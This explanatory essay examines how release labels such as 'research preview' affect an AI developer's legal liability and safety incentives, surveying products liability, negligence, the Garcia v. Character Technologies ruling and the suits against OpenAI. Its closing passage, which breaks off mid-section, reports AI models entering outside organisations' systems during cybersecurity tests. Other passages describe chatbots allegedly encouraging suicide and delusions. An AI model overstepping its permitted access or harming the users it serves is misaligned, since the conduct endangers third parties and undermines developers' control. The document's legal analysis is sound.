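# Product or Research Release: How the Label on an AI Model Affects Its Developer's Incentive to Invest in Safety

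## Release labels and the liability rules behind them

A company that has trained an AI model must decide who may use it, in what form and under what name. It may release the model as a finished product, as a "research preview" or "experimental" version, as a tool for software developers only, or as a file that anyone may download. These descriptions are release labels. If the model later injures someone, a court has to work out what the company owed that person, using legal categories that the company does not choose.

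Companies and the law use the word "product" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. A company may call a model a product because it has a price and a support desk. In law, a product is a thing whose commercial sellers and distributors are liable if it is defective and injures someone. A model can therefore be a product in one sense but not the other. If relabeling a model could move it out of a stricter legal category, the developer could reduce its liability at almost no cost and would have less reason to spend money on preventing harm.

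### What a developer releases

What people call "an AI" usually has three layers. The weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a large file that does nothing until software runs it. A hosted model is that file running on the developer's own computers. Outsiders send it text and get text back through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. An application is what a downstream developer builds on top of the model, such as a pharmacy's help desk with its own instructions to the model, filters and user interface.

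Lawmakers have had trouble drawing lines between these categories. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found the definitions weakest at the boundary between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the structure that arranges them), while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. But the Act also lists APIs among the ways to supply a *model*, so a model hosted behind an API is hard to classify as one or the other.

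The line can decide who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the chatbot application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the application rather than the underlying model, because application-level components had led the model to produce the material.

The layers also differ in how much control the developer keeps. A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, correct faults and cut users off, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Once it posts the weights, it can do none of this, and anyone with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away. Some developers give vetted users fuller access than the public gets. Others use a model only inside their own organisation, which is called internal deployment,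 so there is no release to label.

### The labels in use

As of July 2026, Google's documentation for its Gemini models is unusually explicit about release labels. A "stable" model usually does not change, and Google recommends it for most production apps, meaning software that customers depend on. A "preview" model may also be used in production, typically with billing enabled, but Google may limit how heavily developers can use it and may withdraw it on two weeks' notice. An "experimental" model is typically unsuitable for production, and Google releases it to gather feedback and get updates to developers quickly.

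These labels describe a model's maturity, not its capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google advertised for complex problem-solving, was in preview while the cheaper Flash-Lite was stable. The meanings of the labels also change. *Experimental models*, a Google documentation page from early 2025, described such models as available "in Preview" and explained that this meant "not for production use", but Google opened them to all users. By mid-2026, a business might build on a preview model.

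Other labels are about access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 2026) announced a "limited preview" of the company's flagship model ahead of general release, with what OpenAI called its most robust safeguards to date. "Preview" there meant restricted access more than unfinished work. "Developer-only" also describes who may use a model, while "open weights" describes how it is delivered. "Beta", an older software term, covers almost anything unfinished.

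### Four meanings of "research"

"Research" is the vaguest of the labels, and probably the one a developer could hope to gain the most from legally. It can describe the developer's purpose (to learn something), the intended audience (scientists), the maturity of the model (unfinished and still under study), or the terms of supply (a licence that forbids commercial use).

A release can be research in one sense but not in others. Suppose a company called Brindle opens a chatbot to the public for $20 a month and calls it a research preview. The chatbot is research in the sense of maturity, because Brindle has run half of its planned tests and expects to replace the model within weeks. It isn't research in any other sense, because Brindle built it to win subscribers, anyone with a bank card may use it, and the terms allow business use.

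Real releases are harder to classify because "research" can describe either a model's maturity or its audience. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented a model for biologists and drug developers, open to vetted organisations, including customers such as Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI filed the announcement under "Research" but filed the GPT-5.6 preview under "Product". GPT-Rosalind came out of research preview on 11 September 2026, with published prices to follow on 5 October, but its users were still scientists doing research.

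A legal rule may depend on only one of these meanings. The EU AI Act, which regulates AI but does not compensate people who are injured, excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reads "sole" to mean that a model with any second purpose does not qualify for the exclusion, so Brindle's chatbot would not qualify. Even a model made only for research may not qualify. The position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that researchers lose the exclusion when they publish a model alongside their article, as the big machine-learning conferences encourage them to do.

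### Negligence and products liability

Suppose a Brindle subscriber with flu asks how much paracetamol she can safely take. The chatbot answers eight grams a day, twice the usual adult limit. She follows the advice for several days, damages her liver and sues. In the United States she could bring two main kinds of claim.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A jury compares what Brindle did with what a reasonably careful company would have done in its position. The evidence includes the tests Brindle skipped, the complaints it ignored, and its decision to launch anyway. The subscriber does not have to show that the chatbot is a product or that anyone sold it to her. Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. But developers owe a duty of care over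 purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so if the chatbot had only terrified her, Brindle might have owed her nothing.

Products liability focuses on what the company supplied rather than on how it behaved. The subscriber must show that the chatbot is a product, that Brindle supplied it commercially, that it was defective, and that the defect caused her injury. American law recognises three kinds of defect, and the same overdose could involve any of them.

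- **Manufacturing defect.** The item departs from its maker's own specifications. Brindle trained its model to refuse questions about doses, but an engineer loaded an older file onto some of the servers, and the subscriber's question went to one of them. She can win without proving that anybody was careless. This is strict liability in the proper sense.
- **Design defect.** Every copy came out as Brindle intended, and the intention was the trouble. Brindle could have had the chatbot look up doses in a checked drug table, at little cost, and did not. Under what lawyers call the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the danger against the cost and drawbacks of the safer design. Under the consumer-expectations test, it asks whether the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.
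- **Warning defect.** Brindle's tests had shown that the model got doses wrong, and Brindle did not tell users.

Most injuries from AI models will probably raise questions of design or warning. Every user of a model normally gets the same weights, so a dangerous answer seldom comes from one bad copy, and Ramakrishnan doubts that even egregious flaws in a model's behaviour count as manufacturing defects. He also points out that the risk-utility test for design and the test for warnings are close to negligence in substance. Products liability is strict mainly for manufacturing defects and under the consumer-expectations test.

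The choice of route can still change what a case is worth. A subscriber who has to prove carelessness from Brindle's internal records faces higher legal costs and a less certain outcome, so she may settle for less or never sue. She has a stronger bargaining position if she can base her case on what the chatbot did.

Courts have not settled whether a plaintiff can bring a product liability claim over an AI model. One federal trial court treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that no state court had clearly resolved whether software in general is a product or a service.

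### From the label to the harm

Products liability works after the fact. An article in Lawfare contrasts it with the safety reviews that American regulators carry out before a drug reaches the market: liability gives producers only an indirect incentive to take care, through the lawsuits that injured people bring. So the idea that a release label affects safety rests on a chain with four links:

1. The label changes the legal class of the release.
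2. The legal class changes what the developer can expect to pay for harm.
3. That expected cost changes what the developer spends on safety.
4. That spending changes how much harm occurs.

A label can raise or lower harm by this route only if all four hold, and there are reasons to doubt each.

Courts and legislatures may classify a release without looking at its label. The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey, in an article reviewed in Jotwell, argues for treating AI as a product because of its mass-market distribution and its potential for widespread harm. Brindle's chatbot has both, whatever Brindle calls it. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for American states drafted for the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, would designate the most advanced models as products by statute. Whether the developer sold or commercially distributed the model does affect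 its legal classification. When differently labeled models also differ in this respect, the label may seem to affect liability even though the sale or distribution is responsible.

The legal class may have less effect on a developer's liability costs than it seems, because a developer that escapes products liability still has to take reasonable care under negligence law. Suppose Brindle expects 40 serious injuries a year at $1 million each, and expects to pay for a quarter of them under negligence. If products liability raised that share to a half, Brindle would pay another $10 million a year. If juries reached the same verdicts under the risk-utility test as under negligence, it would pay nothing extra.

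A larger bill gives Brindle a reason to invest in safety only to the extent that the investment would reduce the bill. A company with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so it would lose the same amount in a $5 billion disaster as in a $500 million one. Ramakrishnan adds that careful testing produces documents showing that the developer knew of a danger, and plaintiffs can use them to seek punitive damages, an extra sum that punishes the defendant. A developer that fears lawsuits may therefore test less or write less down.

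Spending money on safety does not always make a model safer. Brindle could pay for months of safety training and publish the weights, and someone could then remove the training in an afternoon. Brindle could also spend the money testing for the wrong thing.

A label may also prevent injuries directly, without a court being involved. A user who sees "experimental" above an answer about paracetamol might check the packet, or she might never notice the word. How many people respond each way is an empirical question that also matters legally, because the consumer-expectations test depends on what ordinary users expect.

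Pistillo describes how leading AI companies have also committed, in their own safety policies, to test for particular capabilities, such as the ability to automate AI research. If a company ties a promised test or published safety report to a full release, it can delay the work by calling the model a preview. Critics made this complaint about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Some legal duties apply even to models with no release label. California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo also discusses, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models.

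## When software and AI models count as products

Relabeling a chatbot as a research preview helps its developer in court only if the new label changes how judges classify the chatbot. American judges usually start from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts in most states follow at least part of the Restatements.

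### The definitions and the reasons for them

Under section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965), a business that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable to the person it injures, however careful the business was. The drafters described products as "chattels" or "articles", meaning movable physical things, as the defence-side legal blogger Bexis (2023) points out in a state-by-state survey. Section 19 of the Third Restatement (1998) defines a product more fully as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items, such as electricity, count when their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible property. Services do not count, even when a business sells them.

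Software on its own is not tangible, so most software cases depend on the words "sufficiently analogous". To decide what is analogous, judges tend to return to the reasons for having products liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a 2026 essay in favour of extending the doctrine to social media, traces those reasons to the California judge Roger Traynor, who argued in 1944 that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective goods even if nobody could prove negligence. A manufacturer can foresee hazards that its customers can't, and it can insure against them and treat the premiums as a cost of doing business. The customer, several steps down the supply chain, had no contract with the factory and little hope of finding out who there had been careless.

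Someone who gets bad advice from an accountant has neither problem, because she dealt with the accountant directly and can ask what a competent one would have done. That is roughly why services stayed outside the doctrine.

By this reasoning, a chatbot with millions of users is much closer to a factory-made good than to an accountant's services. But its output is information, and courts have a separate reason for not treating information as a product. They worry that people would stop writing and publishing if they had to pay for every harmful error, however careful they had been.

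### Information that injures people

The main exception concerns maps. Jeppesen, an American company, turned government flight data into printed charts that pilots followed when landing. After an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) that the chart was a defective product. Its two drawings of the approach appeared to share a scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), over a chart that showed a landing aid the airport did not have. It stressed that Jeppesen mass-produced its charts and did not advise pilots individually. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen lost even though the mistake was in the government procedure it had copied.

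In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to extend product liability to the ideas in a book. Two people had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick mushrooms that turned out to be poisonous. The judges accepted that a book's paper and ink may be a product but excluded its ideas, because "words and ideas have wings we cannot clip". They distinguished the Jeppesen charts as technical tools, like a compass, while the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. The case did not involve software, so the remark was not binding, but later plaintiffs could still argue that software is a product.

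Brindle's paracetamol answer resembles both the chart and the book. The subscriber used the chatbot much as a pilot uses a chart, to get a number she could act on. But the answer was an English sentence, and the same wrong dose printed in a medical handbook would not have made the handbook a product under *Winter*. A California appeals court offered a way around this problem in *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), which SCOCAblog cites. The plaintiff sued over a program that supplied drug information to pharmacy customers, and the court let her proceed on the theory that the program was defective, as distinct from the information it produced.

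Some commentators would abandon the tangibility test. Reutiman argues in a law-review note that judges have badly distorted the meaning of "product" to exclude information, and that the test works poorly for goods such as satellite navigation devices, which are useless without the information they contain.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is a closer precedent for an AI model because it concerned an algorithm with no consumer app around it. New Jersey courts used a private foundation's risk score to help decide which defendants to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation after a released man allegedly killed her son. According to an American Law Institute excerpt of the opinion, both sides accepted section 19's definition of a product, and the Third Circuit held that the score did not meet it. The foundation had not distributed the score commercially, and the judges did not think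 information and recommendations resembled tangible property. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

The EU Court of Justice drew a similar line in *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, because the advice is not part of the newspaper as a physical object. That ruling applied a 1985 directive. Its replacement, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software.

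### The split over apps

Courts have had less trouble with software inside a physical object. In 1992, Alabama's highest court upheld a claim over a faulty memory chip in a General Motors vehicle without considering whether the chip was a product. Courts have treated standalone software differently. Bexis quotes the law professor Michael Rustad, who favours wider liability, as finding in 2022 that no reported case had held a software maker strictly liable for a software defect.

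Phone apps have since divided the courts.

| Ruling | Software at issue | Was it a product? |
|---|---|---|
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (Florida trial court, 2022) | Ride-hailing app | Yes, for claims about its design |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (California trial court, March 2023) | Facebook | No, though the judge left open whether its recommendation algorithms might be |
| *Social Media Cases* (California trial court, October 2023) | Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | No, but negligence claims could proceed |
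| Federal social media litigation (California, 2023) | The same kind of platforms | Not as a whole, but particular features could be |
| *Neville v. Snap* (California trial court, 2024) | Snapchat | Too early to decide, so the claims went ahead |
| *T.V. v. Grindr* (federal court in Florida, August 2024) | Dating app | Yes, the whole app |
| Uber sexual assault litigation (federal court in California, 2024) | Ride-hailing app | Yes, although two California state judges had called the same app part of a transport service |
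| *Ameer v. Lyft* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 2025) | Ride-hailing app | Yes |

Only *Ameer* comes from an appeals court. The others are trial-court rulings, which no other judge has to follow, and most came before any facts had been proved.

The two big social media proceedings of 2023 are the most useful to compare because the judges faced much the same allegations and reached different answers. Thousands of young users and their families allege that features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications made them addicted and ill. In the state proceeding, the judge dismissed all four product claims. According to SCOCAblog, she reasoned that platforms are intangible and everyone uses them differently, so neither the consumer-expectations test nor the risk-utility test would give a stable answer. She thought applying products liability would mean forcing "a four-dimensional peg into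 a three-dimensional hole", and that negligence was flexible enough to handle the allegations.

SCOCAblog answers that the point about varied use confuses the output with the product. A hammer is the same product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. Instagram users each see different posts, but the company gives them all the same scrolling and notification system. I find this persuasive for software in general, and it also applies to Brindle, whose subscribers all get the same weights and filters.

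The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, assessed each feature separately because she thought that asking whether a whole platform is a product was too crude. She asked whether the feature resembled a physical thing or was closer to "ideas, content, and free expression". She treated parental controls as products because they resemble the locks on medicine bottles and televisions, and limits on screen time because they resemble timers. By Bexis's count, all six alleged defects survived. Bexis objects that no state's law supports the method, that even the plaintiffs had not proposed it, and that almost any function has a physical counterpart. The last objection has some force. A drug-dose lookup in Brindle's chatbot would resemble a printed dosage chart, and a lawyer could then argue from the Jeppesen cases that the chart is a product too.

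Plaintiffs have a reason to call a website a product. A claim about the site's design is more likely to get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from claims over what their users post. Bexis calls the product theory a "smokescreen" for getting around Section 230.

The plaintiffs also argued to Gonzalez Rogers that the companies had turned their platforms into products by calling them products, but this did not persuade her to treat the platforms as products across the board. If calling something a product does not make it one, it is hard to see why a different label would stop it from being one. According to Bexis (2025), the judge in *Grindr* looked at how the company had designed, mass-marketed and made money from the app, and a company can change its label without changing any of those.

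### A verdict without a product claim

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Her case belonged to the California state proceeding, so the jury did not consider a product claim. It found that the companies were negligent in designing and running the platforms, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

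The companies won the argument over product status in 2023 but still lost the trial, and a developer that relabelled its chatbot could lose in the same way.

Negligence claims can fail too. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that by December 2026 a California appeals court had refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against the social media companies. Bexis describes a 2023 Alabama case, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, in which the creator of an electronic protocol for heart tests owed no duty to a patient because interpreting the results was the doctors' job. A developer whose model advises professionals might make the same argument. Product status would help plaintiffs most in cases like these, where they were injured but a court doubts that the developer owed them a duty of care.

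### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He became attached to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he shot himself moments after exchanging messages with it. The app was free, but he had paid for the premium version, which cost $9.99 a month.

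On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks only whether it would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was not a product. Conway held that it was, but only "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", and not from ideas or expressions within it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a law firm's note on the case, quotes the passage. The alleged defects on the app side of the line, which Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, list, were these:

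- The characters used human mannerisms.
- The company did not confirm users' ages.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- Users had no way to report a problem.

Conway accepted that conversations with the characters may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that these conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

That reasoning is weaker than it looks. A book can harm a reader only because a publisher designed and printed it, yet *Winter* still keeps the book's ideas outside products liability. The distinction between an app and its ideas also comes from cases about ride-hailing and social media, where the company supplies the software and other people supply the words, whereas Character.AI's own model wrote most of the words. An age check is clearly part of the app, but the human mannerisms included typed hesitations such as "Uhm", which are both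 a design choice and text.

In practice, the line between ideas and apps may affect how lawyers write complaints more than who can sue. If Brindle's subscriber complains that the chatbot told her to take eight grams, she is complaining about an idea. Any competent lawyer would instead present the same injury as a complaint about an app, by alleging that Brindle released a chatbot with no drug table and no rule against giving doses.

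The claims against Google matter to any company that supplies a model to someone else. According to the complaint, two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release a chatbot model, LaMDA, in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left, founded Character Technologies and launched their app about a year later. Google then provided cloud computing, and in August 2024 it agreed to license the startup's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let the claims against it proceed on the theory that it was a component manufacturer, like a firm that supplies brakes to a carmaker. The complaint alleged that Google had contributed technology and infrastructure and "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app.

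Two other parts of the ruling would survive even if a higher court rejected the product holding. According to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), Conway found that the complaint adequately alleged a duty of care, partly because the defendants allegedly knew the risks and released the app anyway. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech under the First Amendment.

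No higher court has reviewed the ruling. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, and Conway denied permission for an early appeal in July 2025. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI had settled by June 2026. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* had warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The settlement did not resolve whether this one did, and later courts can decide how much weight to give the ruling.

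### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI now faces the largest group of chatbot injury suits. On 3 February 2026, a judge of the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, agreed to coordinate 12 of them as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The plaintiffs include relatives of people who killed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported coordination, but two plaintiffs opposed it.

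The plaintiffs' lawyers seem to have learned from *Garcia*. They attack ChatGPT's persistent memory of personal details, its humanlike manner, its tendency to flatter users, agree with them and prolong conversations, and its round-the-clock availability. They present these as design features, so their claims don't depend on any particular thing ChatGPT wrote.

The coordination order does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The judge decided only that the cases had enough in common to be handled together. McWaters and Stubblefield read too much into the proceeding's name when they take it as a sign that courts are becoming more receptive to product claims. The judge who eventually decides the question will have nearby examples on each side, the 2023 social media ruling and *Neville v. Snap*, but neither is binding.

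*Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case in California, has not settled the question either. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the suit in favour of a parallel state case because the state case might not resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The estate has pleaded both strict liability and negligence for design and for warnings, so it can lose the argument over product status and still pursue negligence.

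State governments have mostly chosen legal claims that don't depend on whether software is a product. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, in a complaint that calls ChatGPT a dangerous product. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can sue over a misleading statement about a service as easily as one about a product. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so its suit is not limited to what the company released. Lawyers for private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on the same day and expect them to join the coordinated proceeding.

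In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, and that the company is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. In an earlier motion in one of the suits, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

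The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The argument is hard to make in Florida, because trial courts there rejected it in *Brookes*, *Grindr* and *Garcia*. OpenAI has a better case on the facts than Character Technologies had, because factual information that a gunman used looks more like the contents of a book than a missing age check does.

### Whether the product frame suits AI

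Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should treat AI as a product even where the law allows it. Catherine Sharkey is the most prominent supporter. Bryan Choi and Ketan Ramakrishnan worry about how the word "product" affects a jury. The two sides disagree about a few separate premises.

Sharkey starts with mass distribution, which is his least controversial point and the situation Traynor had in mind. Ramakrishnan does not really contest this and accepts that classifying models as products may be defensible overall.

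They disagree about whether an injury from a model usually comes from its design. Ramakrishnan argues that it often doesn't. Developers write some parts of a system deliberately, such as the standing instructions for how a model should behave, and a jury can sensibly ask whether different instructions would have been safer. But developers get the weights through automated trial and error, so he describes the weights as discovered rather than designed. If Brindle's instructions were faultless and its model still had a hidden tendency to double doses, the complaint would really be that Brindle did not test enough. The jury would still have to consider an "alternative design", which would be an indirect way of asking about testing.

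Sharkey replies that choices about training settings, data cleaning and testing can all serve as evidence in a products liability claim. Ramakrishnan concedes this but says that framing AI as a product distorts how much those choices matter. Choi similarly objects that courts will examine the AI system as "a discrete entity or object" and play down the human work behind it.

California's standard jury instructions give jurors a version of the risk-utility test for design defects and the reasonable-care standard for negligence. Only the negligence instruction naturally leads jurors to ask how Brindle tested its chatbot before launch, or why it launched when it did.

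Some failures hardly fit the design instruction. Suppose Brindle's software flags dangerous conversations for human review, and a warning about paracetamol sits unread for a week because Brindle employs only two reviewers. The chatbot and the flagging software both worked as designed. Ramakrishnan gives a harder example, in which a separate model monitors all of a developer's other models for misuse and misses something. Whether that counts as a product defect would depend on how closely the developer had connected the two systems, which has nothing to do with how careful the developer was.

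Many states let a plaintiff claim both defect and negligence, but Ramakrishnan thinks this only partly helps, because the jury hears the same evidence and story for both claims. He cites *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), in which a California appeals court held that the company could not have been negligent in designing a Chevrolet Blazer if the design was not defective. A jury that found no defect in Brindle's chatbot might feel obliged to clear Brindle of negligence too.

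The last premise concerns whose safety the law protects. Products liability developed to protect consumers, and the consumer-expectations test still focuses on them. The test suits the subscriber with the damaged liver, but it works badly for someone whom a user attacks with the model's help. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser maker partly because the victims could not show that the fertiliser, which the bombers had used as an explosive, was less safe than a farmer would expect. The victims' own expectations were irrelevant to the test. A developer facing that rule would have more reason to protect its customers than to protect strangers.

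These are mostly predictions about how jurors and judges will think, and Ramakrishnan supports them with jury instructions and past cases rather than experiments on jurors. They are plausible, but the effect could be small. The K.G.M. verdict shows that a jury can decide a complaint about software design under negligence alone. Ramakrishnan also proposes changing negligence law so that a model's behaviour could sometimes be enough to get a case to a jury, for example when the model does something closely analogous to a crime. If courts adopted that rule, plaintiffs would have much less reason to argue that a model is a product.

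### Bare weights

Nearly all the rulings that treat software as a product concern consumer phone apps. It is harder to apply the same tests to a file of model weights, and no court appears to have decided whether such a file is a product.

A downloaded file is as intangible as an app. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that digital files for 3D printing were not "articles", and in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), another held that stolen source code was not a "good". Both courts were interpreting statutes on other subjects, tariffs and stolen property, so the cases are only suggestive.

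Model weights are only partly like physical goods. Everyone who downloads the file gets an identical copy, which favours product status, but a consumer can't do much with the file alone. *Winter* helps the plaintiff a little, because people use weights to get a result, as they would use a compass, and don't read them for ideas. However, the result is usually text, so the defendant can argue that the harm came from expression.

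Gonzalez Rogers's feature-by-feature test gives a plaintiff far fewer features to challenge in weights, which have no parental controls, screen-time limits or reporting buttons. Three of the four defects in *Garcia* concern things that an app builder adds. Only the human mannerisms could come from the weights themselves, through training. A plaintiff would have to argue that the training was a defective design, and Ramakrishnan's objection about discovered weights is strongest against that argument. *Rodgers* is also an unfavorable precedent for the plaintiff, because the risk score there was a formula without an app, and the foundation did not distribute it commercially.

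She could try the component theory used against Google. Conway allowed it because Google had allegedly helped build its technology into the finished app. Suppose Brindle posts its weights online and a stranger builds a medical chatbot with them. Brindle has supplied a component but taken no part in the integration, so the plaintiff would need to show that the component itself was defective, which again raises the question of whether the weights are a product. If Brindle's engineers had spent a month helping the stranger adapt the model, her claim would be much more like the one against Google, even if Brindle had released the weights under the same label.

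## When a release counts as commercial supply, deployment or research

Even if every court treated chatbots as products, products liability would not cover everything an AI company does with a model. Section 1 of the Third Restatement limits it to those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products", so an injured person must show that the company supplied the model to somebody and did so commercially. Someone who gives a neighbour a faulty ladder, for example, has supplied a product but not as a business, so the neighbour can sue only for negligence.

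A supply can be commercial even if it is free. Under section 20(b), which Ramakrishnan quotes, commercial distributors include those who provide products to promote the products themselves or "some other commercial activity". Free shampoo samples are an example. If Brindle dropped its $20 fee and used the free chatbot to attract customers for a paid one, it would still be a commercial distributor.

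Courts have extended strict liability beyond ordinary sales. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), California's Supreme Court applied it to businesses that lease or lend goods. But Ramakrishnan points out that the defendants in such cases belonged to a chain of distribution and acted from a commercial motive. An AI company can do serious harm without belonging to such a chain or having a commercial motive.

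### Harm without a commercial supply

Ramakrishnan tests the limits of the doctrine on a series of cases. His answers, which assume that models are products, come out as follows.

| What the developer does | Products liability? | Negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the weights carelessly, and an insider steals them | No | Yes |
| Moves the weights carelessly to a government for classified testing, and a foreign adversary intercepts them | No | Yes |
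| Gives a copy to an outside safety tester without proper vetting, and someone there steals it | No | Yes |
| Uses the model inside its own business, and the model harms an outsider | No | Yes |
| Publishes the weights with no commercial motive | Almost certainly not | Yes, unless a court makes a policy exception |
| Publishes the weights to promote another part of its business | Arguably | Yes, unless a court makes a policy exception |

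Courts sometimes refuse to hold a careless defendant responsible for another person's crime, which could weaken the negligence claims over stolen weights. They refuse less often when the stolen item was very dangerous and the harm was easy to foresee. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A claimant could make the same argument about a model that could help someone make a weapon.

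The case about moving weights is realistic. Ramakrishnan cites a report that OpenAI staff physically carried one model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a partner that was installing the model for its own work. Delivering weights to a government customer looks more like commercial supply than delivering them to a safety tester, so whether a transfer counts as commercial supply may depend on the contract.

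For internal deployment, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer using an unreleased model as a sales agent to promote its other chatbots on message boards. The model encourages a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. Ramakrishnan thinks there has "clearly" been no distribution. That seems right for an agent that approaches people who never asked for it, but it is less clear for a help-desk chatbot that a shop invites its customers to use. Although the shop keeps the software on its own servers, it offers the chatbot to the public to sell other things, and section 20(b) is about roughly that kind of free supply.

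The line between safety testing and commercial supply is similarly unclear. A laboratory that checks a model for dangerous abilities is not a customer, but a bank that gets the model a month early, reports some bugs and then signs a contract is at least partly one. A developer might describe both as having "private testing access".

Whether publishing a model's weights counts as commercial supply depends on the developer's motive. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a teenager downloads a model, and it leads them to self-harm because the developer never tested for that behaviour. If the developer published the weights to increase demand for something it sells, such as computing power to run them, the release was arguably commercial. If it had no such motive, the same injury from the same model gives the teenager a negligence claim and probably no other.

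Courts could close these gaps by treating internal use and non-commercial publication as distribution. Ramakrishnan objects that products liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution, not only the original maker. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a model's weights for free and puts them in a free public app. If liability no longer required a commercial motive, he too would be liable for defects he had no means of finding. Judges could make an exception for him, but each exception would make the law harder to predict. This is a good objection to stretching the common law but a weaker one to legislation, because a legislature can write a rule that covers companies' internal use and leaves hobbyists out.

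### Models that broke out of tests in 2026

By the summer of 2026, internal testing was known to have caused harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January.

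The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

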